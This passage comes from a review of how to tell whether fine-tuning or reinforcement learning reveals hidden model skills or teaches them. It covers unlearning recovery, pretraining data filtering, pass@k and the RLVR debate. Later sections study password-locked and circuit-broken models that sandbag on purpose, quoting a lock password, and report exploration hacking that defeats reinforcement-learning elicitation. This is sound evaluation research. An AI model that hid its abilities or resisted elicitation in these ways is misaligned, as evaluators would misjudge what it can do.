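recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

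For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In one experiment with historical dates, stronger unlearning reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, yet fine-tuning still restored much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

The rate slightly overstates the recovery because the questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right. If the original model scores 80% after fine-tuning, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing leaves about 45 points out of 55, so the unlearned model still recovers most of the knowledge, about 83%.

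### Why relearning can't explain the recovery

Relearning could explain these results only if the training facts revealed the test facts. To check this as strictly as possible, Deeb and Roger invented people with random names and birth years. They took a model that had not previously been trained on any of these people, fine-tuned it on most of the birth years, and tested it on the rest. The highest score they could get was 31.2%.

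That is close to guessing. They tried six learning rates and recorded the score after each of six passes through the data, which gave 36 chances for a lucky result. If the model had guessed independently each time on two test sets of 157 questions each, the best of the 36 scores would average about 30%. The training therefore taught the model little or nothing about the missing birthdays.

This control covers only the invented birthdays. For the other datasets, the researchers relied on their choice of facts, removing near-duplicates from a set of questions about biological and cyber weapons and dividing a general knowledge test into broad categories with little overlap. Any improvement from learning the question format should largely cancel out, because the original model received the same fine-tuning. Relearning seems very unlikely to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

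Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so the model recovered little or nothing in those cases. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. An experimenter who practises on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about facts learned in pretraining.

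The birthdays dataset also shows how easily a held-out test can go wrong. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the forgotten information under all the unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

Recovery on V is strong evidence that the knowledge was there, but failure to recover it is weaker evidence that it was gone. If a model hid each fact in a different way, learning to reveal some facts might not help with the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others from the same dataset. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought it back to 83%. So the method can work even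 when the model has to distinguish between very similar facts, though this was an artificial case.

### The format of the training questions

Later studies confirm that knowledge can come back after training on different material, and show that the form of the training questions can matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 fictional authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, then asked it for those authors' full names. For example, they asked who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

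The researchers compared fine-tuning the model on two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second covered the full names of different authors. Training on the second set consistently brought back more of the missing names, even though the set contained none of them. With one unlearning setting, training on the first set restored nothing even after many steps, while training on the second restored names after only a few.

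This result is surprising because the first set included the names that the test asked for. The second set couldn't have taught the model those names, so the model must still have known them. The result also means that a held-out test can miss hidden knowledge if the fine-tuning questions have the wrong form. Researchers should therefore use the same question format for training and testing, but different facts.

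Training on meaningless filler text can seem to restore knowledge a model has unlearned. An earlier benchmark found that models recovered more when the training text was closer to the forgotten subject. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's training sets differed in size, so a single pass gave some models more training steps than others. They gave every set the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training. In a test on Harry Potter, filler text then did about as well as text about the books. But they measured how closely the model's wording matched its answers before unlearning, so part of the rise in score could reflect better fluency rather than recovered facts.

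*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a smaller Llama model. After unlearning, the model got none of the forgotten questions right. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning on 10% of them raised its accuracy on the others to more than 60%. The training and test questions were different but could still share information, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unrelated facts.

The size of the increase in held-out score can also mislead. Suppose one unlearned model goes from 25% to 60% on held-out facts after fine-tuning, and another goes from 50% to 65%. The second ends up with more of the knowledge, even though its score rose less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore uses the final held-out score, and compares unlearning methods at points where the models had nearly the same score before fine-tuning.

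### Models that never had the knowledge

A test on facts separate from the training examples can reveal knowledge that the examples could not have taught. Researchers can also give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge, to measure how much the examples could teach. This helps estimate the chance that a change would work without the skill, which is the hardest number to estimate in the earlier calculation.

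O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built models that allow this comparison. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. This filter barely affected the models' general knowledge.

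The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas most earlier protections added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Deeb and Roger needed only 628 questions to restore most of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden, although they used a different model and different tests.

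Even this fine-tuning could count as small under the Codex paper's definition, since its 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the pretraining data. Yet it consisted of two passes through more than 24,000 documents on the subject.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives an especially clear contrast. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles for the same number of steps. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. But models that had learned the subject in pretraining, and were then trained to disrupt their use of it, soon began to answer correctly again. The Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught them the subject, so these models must still have known it.

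The filtered models might have done badly only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might contain the missing knowledge. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about 2 points, so a lack of practice with the format can't explain the gap between them.

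Even the filtered models scored above the 25% expected from guessing. They may have kept some relevant knowledge or used clues in the answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions in the full test right, and three other language models all chose the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions before calculating the scores above, but weaker clues may remain. When they tested each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

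These models are a good "cannot" baseline for factual questions asked without help. They could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because they could still read. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. They found that it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a scientific question, but not to adopt a toxic style.

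Cost is the main drawback. Pretraining for this project took place under a $476,000 computing contract, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has a particular skill can seldom afford to train a second model without that skill.

### Skills that don't divide into facts

Some skills can't be split into separate facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on one problem usually helps with others because the same ideas keep coming up. If a model improves on held-out problems after fine-tuning, it may have learned those ideas during the experiment. So Deeb and Roger removed from their weapons dataset questions that required a skill, such as working out which inputs would make a piece of code return a certain value.

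Languages and arithmetic have the same problem. Fine-tuning on Korean sentences teaches vocabulary and grammar that a model can use in new sentences, and fine-tuning on multiplication teaches a method that works for new numbers. Researchers can make training and test questions less alike, for example by using different programming languages, but loops and functions work much the same way in most of them.

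For such skills, researchers can compare how quickly two models learn. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text, so one could hardly distinguish them using an ordinary test.

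Next, they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned much faster. The same thing happened with a pair of models where one had learned multiplication and division and the other only addition and subtraction. As a control, Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the imitation training did not cause the formerly bilingual model's speed.

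*The Unseen Threat* (2026) makes the same comparison for image classifiers. It counts the passes through the data that a classifier needs to relearn the images it was supposed to forget. If the classifier needs far fewer passes than one retrained without those images, the paper treats this as a sign of leftover knowledge.

Faster learning doesn't show that the whole skill was already there. A French speaker may learn Italian faster because the languages are similar, without already knowing Italian. Researchers also need a comparison model that is otherwise very similar, because a larger or better-trained model may learn faster even if it starts with no relevant skill.

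### A checklist of controls

A researcher who wants to claim that fine-tuning revealed a skill should use as many of these controls as the skill allows:

- Test the model on held-out items that the training examples can't help with. Use the same question format as in training, and check for duplicates and shared facts. For a skill such as programming, treat an improvement on new items as compatible with either teaching or elicitation.
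- Test the model again on the original test, and report the score for each type of answer. If it falls, look for a shortcut or an unbalanced set of training examples before crediting the model with a latent skill.
- Change any feature of the test that could give the answer away, such as the position of a misleading sentence or the length of the correct option. The part of the gain that survives is better evidence of the skill.
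- Give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that is known to lack the skill. If the model in question rises from 30% to 75% and the comparison model rises from 30% to 40%, teaching could plausibly account for about 10 of the 45 points. If both reach 75%, the improvement is no evidence that the skill was there before.
- If no such model exists, train a copy on examples with shuffled answers to see how much of the gain comes from the format, or try the method on a copy that has deliberately been taught part of the skill.
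- Choose the learning rate and the length of training on a separate set of questions, as with a choice among prompts.

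## Could the model already produce the right answer before training?

Researchers can also test the original model without training it. They ask it the same question hundreds of times and look for a correct answer. If they find one, later training did not make that answer possible.

### Counting the tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

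pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer that comes up once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. A researcher who took only one sample would almost certainly miss it.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and use an estimator from the Codex paper:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them contain neither correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give only 67%, and on average that shortcut underestimates pass@k.

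Extra tries also help a model that is only guessing. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%, of being right at least once in 16 tries. The check therefore needs tasks that are very hard to get right by guessing, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

Even on mathematics problems, a model given many tries can reach the right answer by guessing. Much of the research below uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone picking numbers at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024 tries.

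### What is within a model's reach

A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, so in a strict sense it can produce almost any answer. Li and Liu instead consider the behaviours it can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training, which they call the model's accessible support. Training is elicitation if it only makes behaviours in this set more common, and it creates a capability if it adds new behaviours to the set.

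Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of response y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

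Suppose the correct response has a probability of 0.1% and earns 1 more in reward than any other, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 96%. Anyone who compared only the scores before and after would think the model had learned something new. The same training has very different effects on rarer responses:

| Probability before training | Probability after training |
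|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0 |

The formula assumes perfect optimisation, and some of the experiments below left out the penalty, so it is a guide to what reweighting can do rather than a prediction for any particular run.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations, or regimes:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour readily, and the training examples or preferences make it more dependable. Learning to follow a format is often like this.
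- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare in single answers but appears with repeated sampling, as in the 0.1% example.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Training then needs help from something else, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.
- In unsupported regimes, neither the examples nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so training has nothing to copy or reinforce. The model needs new information or a different kind of training.

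The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one depends on how many samples the researcher can draw. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With 256 tries, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer rises from about 3% to 92%, so the ability looks new. With 100,000 tries, the original model would almost certainly have produced one, so the training looks like elicitation. Li and Liu accept that the boundary is always relative to a budget. A claim that a skill was latent is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of tries.

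### Do the original models catch up?

In 2025, this check led to a dispute over reasoning models. Developers had made models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Many people thought this taught models new ways to reason.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. For mathematics, they ran Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six tests, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better on a single try, but after tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and then overtook them. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

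In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved almost no problems that the originals could not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, all of them among the 23 that the original could solve. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved all but one of those. Luck is unlikely to explain the programming result, because a guessed program hardly ever passes its tests.

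For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution used sound reasoning. They also tested a model that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It scored well above the original model however many tries they allowed, so the method can detect a new ability when training adds one.

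They concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but that the models lose some of the rarer ones. This fits the results well. They also made the stronger claim that all the trained models' reasoning already existed in the originals, but the evidence for this is thinner. Part of that evidence is a measurement of how probable the trained model's responses were under the original model, which was made on only two problems.

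### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The original models may have caught up partly by reaching the right number through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 tries. The original caught up when only the answer counted, but the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

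This objection is serious because AIME answers are easy to guess in 1,024 tries. But the judge was an AI model with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and they confirmed some of its hardest decisions by hand. Even so, small error rates matter with so many tries. If a model reaches the right number through flawed reasoning 50 times, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of such solutions, it has a 39% chance of approving at least one. Such errors would make the original model look more capable than it is. The judge might also have rejected sound solutions because they were badly laid out, which would make the model look less capable.

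Wen and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the flawed responses. Only a quarter of the right answers then come from sound reasoning, but a sound response is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a flawed one. The proof helps explain why training works, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time.

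### Longer training and new combinations

Another reply was that the experiments had stopped too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, widens it. But more passes through the same problems don't seem to be enough to widen the range. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries.

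They explain that the model makes eight attempts at each problem during training. If one attempt succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around one in eight, so 256 tries would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 256 tries on average still has a 37% chance of failing all 256 tries.

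A more convincing experiment trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. There was no success to reinforce, but training could still make the failed answers less likely and other answers more likely. This raised pass@256 slightly above the original model's on difficult tests. A method based on this idea scored 63.3% on AIME 2025 with 256 tries, compared with 53.3% for the original, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it beat the original by at most 0.4 percentage points.

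*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that had little success for a long time and then suddenly began to solve their training problems. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new strategies. That may be right, but a sudden rise doesn't prove it, because training can also abruptly turn a response the model rarely gave before into its usual one.

Tasks that combine several skills provide better evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model did much better at combining skills if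 it first learned them separately and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on a test of generalisation, compared with 10.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the combined tasks. In such cases the model may have had the separate skills before reinforcement learning but not the ability to combine them.

### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reduced the training data to a single example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved models' performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that single examples could work better than larger datasets.

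One mathematics problem can teach a model very little chemistry. Even if the model attempts the problem thousands of times, the grader compares every attempt with the same stored answer, so the rewards together can't supply more information than that answer contains. For a whole number from 0 to 999, that is about 10 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate problems would add at most another 10 bits. The wording of the problem could supply more, especially in the paper's most effective example, which the researchers wrote to draw on several subjects.

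But learning from a small amount of outside information doesn't always mean that a model already had the skill. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, started with little more than the rules and couldn't play well, but became extremely strong by playing against itself. Repeating one mathematics problem provides far less varied practice than millions of games of Go, so existing ability is the better explanation here. That argument gets weaker as reinforcement learning covers more problems and runs for longer.

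### Rewards that ignore the answer

Some models improve even when they are rewarded at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model the mathematics. But Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the improvement largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

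Researchers suspected that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore introduced a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on these problems. If the model had memorised the MATH-500 answers, random rewards may just have made it recall them more often, in which case the training revealed knowledge of the answers rather than skill at mathematics.

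One alternative explanation is clipping, the limit that training algorithms usually place on how far one update can change a response's probability. Clipping may favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models instead benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

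Leaks can't explain all the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of its original training. Neither correct nor random rewards helped early versions much. By the end of the main pretraining stage, the model started at 2.5%, and correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. After a little more training on selected text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

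The later version also gained more when both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The quality of the responses can't explain that difference, so it must come from what each version had already learned.

The effect was erratic, though. That average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. A failure to improve under random rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a skill. Researchers also need to report the average of all runs, because picking the best one by its test score brings back information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only teach the model a more reliable way of generating its answers.

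### The dispute in late 2026

Recent studies mostly support the view that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 tries, and its average success rate on a single try was 23.5%. Short training mainly taught another small model to mark its answer in the way the grader expected, but a further 2,000 steps improved the answers themselves, from 30.0% correct to 40.8%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that training changes a model's choice of outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

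Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the score on one try from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 tries both models scored about 61%. The trained model usually began with the word "Alright". Making the original model begin with that word, which has no mathematical content, recovered 35% of the gain.

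Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid that used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, and the original model's everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain. In a typical answer of 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens, which is enough to pass on a good deal of mathematics, so the result doesn't mean the original model had 90.5% of the ability. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries (pass@256), significantly more than the trained model. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggested, although Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't establish that training created new reasoning.

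These experiments suggest that most of the improvement came from abilities the models already had, and that training sometimes added a smaller amount of new ability. The experiments mostly involved mathematics and used models with at most 32 billion parameters. They don't show what much longer training does to much larger models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers also report which problems a model could solve before training but not afterwards, because an average score hides such losses.

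### What a rare correct answer is worth

Pass@k depends on a checker to pick out correct answers. A model that guesses four-digit codes at random has a 63% chance of opening a safe within 10,000 tries. It doesn't know the code and succeeds only because the lock rejects every wrong guess. Picking out one correct answer from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, which the checker supplies. A programmer with a good set of tests can therefore use a model that is right once in 1,000 tries, but someone who can't tell a correct chemical procedure from 999 wrong ones gains much less from it.

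A rare success is evidence of partial skill if it happens much more often than guessing would produce. If a guesser would succeed once in a million tries and the model succeeds once in 1,000, the model must have some relevant knowledge or skill. Success on many new problems, with sound reasoning, is much stronger evidence than one correct answer. But Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success, and once in 1,000 tries is not reliable. To show that the model had the whole skill, a researcher would need to find a fair prompt under which it usually succeeds without training.

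Finding no correct answer is harder to interpret. If 1,000 samples are all wrong, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A response with a 0.1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in those samples, yet the reweighting described above could raise its probability to 96%.

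## Does fine-tuning recover ability that was deliberately hidden?

The checks so far don't measure how often fine-tuning succeeds when a model has a latent skill. The earlier calculation assumed 90%. To measure the actual rate, researchers need models that are known to have the skill, and one way to get them is to take a capable model and hide something it can do. Password-locked models work for this because anyone with the password can confirm that the skill is still there.

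### How to lock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues started with two copies of a capable model. They made the first copy as good at a task as they could. Then they trained the second copy to imitate the first when the question included a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. Most of the other training questions came with a decoy, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the model would learn to react only to the password. The weak model was trained on the strong model's answers, so it made a real attempt at each question. A locked model therefore answers as a less able model would, rather than refusing.

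A forum post, *Password-locked models*, describes a simpler version of the design, in which the model learns to answer easy questions correctly every time but hard ones only with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked whole tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
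| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the bug in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

They then fine-tuned each locked model on demonstrations without the password and tested it on a fifth of the problems, which they had kept out of all training.

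### One demonstration or several hundred

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One program can't teach a model to write thousands of others, so fine-tuning recovered ability the model already had, as the diagnostic requires.

Fine-tuning needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A letter from A to D supplies about two bits, and a model can easily memorise a handful of letters without changing how it answers other questions. But a few hundred letters are far too few to supply the facts behind thousands of other questions.

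In programming, mathematics and multiple choice, the fine-tuned models scored nearly as well as they did with the password, but in explaining bugs they scored much lower. The hidden skill in explaining bugs came from reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations used as demonstrations were apparently a poor match for it. The gap almost closed when the researchers instead used explanations written by the strong copy. Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, also left a gap on many tasks, no matter how many the researchers used. A disappointing result may therefore reflect the demonstrations more than the model's ability.

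With good demonstrations, fine-tuning recovered most or all of the hidden skill on all four tasks. For locks of this kind, 90% seems like a reasonable estimate of how often fine-tuning works, though the true rate may be higher.

### Unlocking one subject unlocks others

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of what a model is hiding. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, such as one difficulty level in mathematics or one group of MMLU subjects. In mathematics, the models did as well on the remaining parts as if the demonstrations had covered everything. On MMLU they usually did, though the result varied by subject. In one model with both programming and mathematics locked, demonstrations of either skill helped unlock the other.

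This spread is useful evidence against teaching, because a correct program doesn't contain the solution to a geometry problem.

The researchers had expected that using a separate password for each subject would stop unlocking from spreading between subjects, but it spread about as well as with a single password. The separate locks were also weaker to begin with, since the models scored higher without the password and lower with it than models with a single password did. Locking spread too, and the model performed badly even on a subject the researchers had left out of the locking. Both results suggest that the training taught the model a general tendency to answer badly, which fine-tuning on a few good answers in any subject can undo. A model that hid each skill separately could be much harder to unlock.

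### Rewards instead of demonstrations

For some tasks, people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In the simplest, the locked model wrote solutions to 640 problems, a grader marked them, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics because Pythia 1B is so bad at math that a model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce. It failed on a model trained to output random tokens when not given the password. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports the same contrast on newer models, where reinforcement learning failed on a strongly locked model that supervised fine-tuning fully unlocked in about 100 steps.

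### A lock that is harder to open

Password-locking trains a model to produce different words. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit-breaking to password-locked models. This training also pushes a model's internal activity far from its usual state whenever the password is missing.

They then compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability that circuit-breaking had hidden. They recommended using fine-tuning wherever possible.

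A later comparison shows that this advice depends on having enough data. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of lock on two Mistral models, the base version and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give about 25%.

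| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the model's reply with a promise of the correct answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tune with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Add noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

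On the password-locked models, writing the first few words of the reply worked better than fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. None of the methods in the table worked well on the circuit-broken instruct model, so Hofstätter and colleagues' finding that prompts can unlock such models doesn't hold for every model and every prompt.

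### Did steering really fail?

Steering can help address the worry that fine-tuning teaches a model a skill instead of recovering a hidden one. It doesn't change the model's weights and can be done without correct answers, so if it restores a skill, the model already had that skill.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that earlier attempts used the wrong kind of steering. The usual method adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity. Theirs sets the activity to a particular value:

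h → h + (t − h·v) v

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer, and v is the direction in which that activity differs, on average, between runs with and without the password. The product h·v is the current position along that direction, and t is the average position when the password is present. The formula moves the position to t and leaves the rest of the layer's activity unchanged.

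In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers moved it from the first value to the second, the score stayed low until about 61% of the way, or roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, only 29% of the way, recovered just 26% of the lost performance. A push that stops short of the threshold can therefore be mistaken for evidence that steering doesn't work.

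Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions. When Le and colleagues tried it on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% on two Mistral models but only 44% on a Gemma model. The method sets the same value for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers.

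A practical drawback of this method is that the researchers found v and t by running the locked models with the password, and an evaluator who has the password doesn't need to steer. Le and colleagues suggest that a few examples of honest behaviour could replace the password as the reference.

A companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), compared locks installed by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit-breaking. Changing a single layer restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs with the first three kinds of lock, with a median recovery of 96%. With circuit-breaking, changing a single layer failed at every layer, because many layers disrupt the model's internal activity and later ones undo the repair. The researchers could restore the skill only by replaying the internal activity that the password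 produces, which is close to entering the password.

### Disturbing a model instead of teaching it

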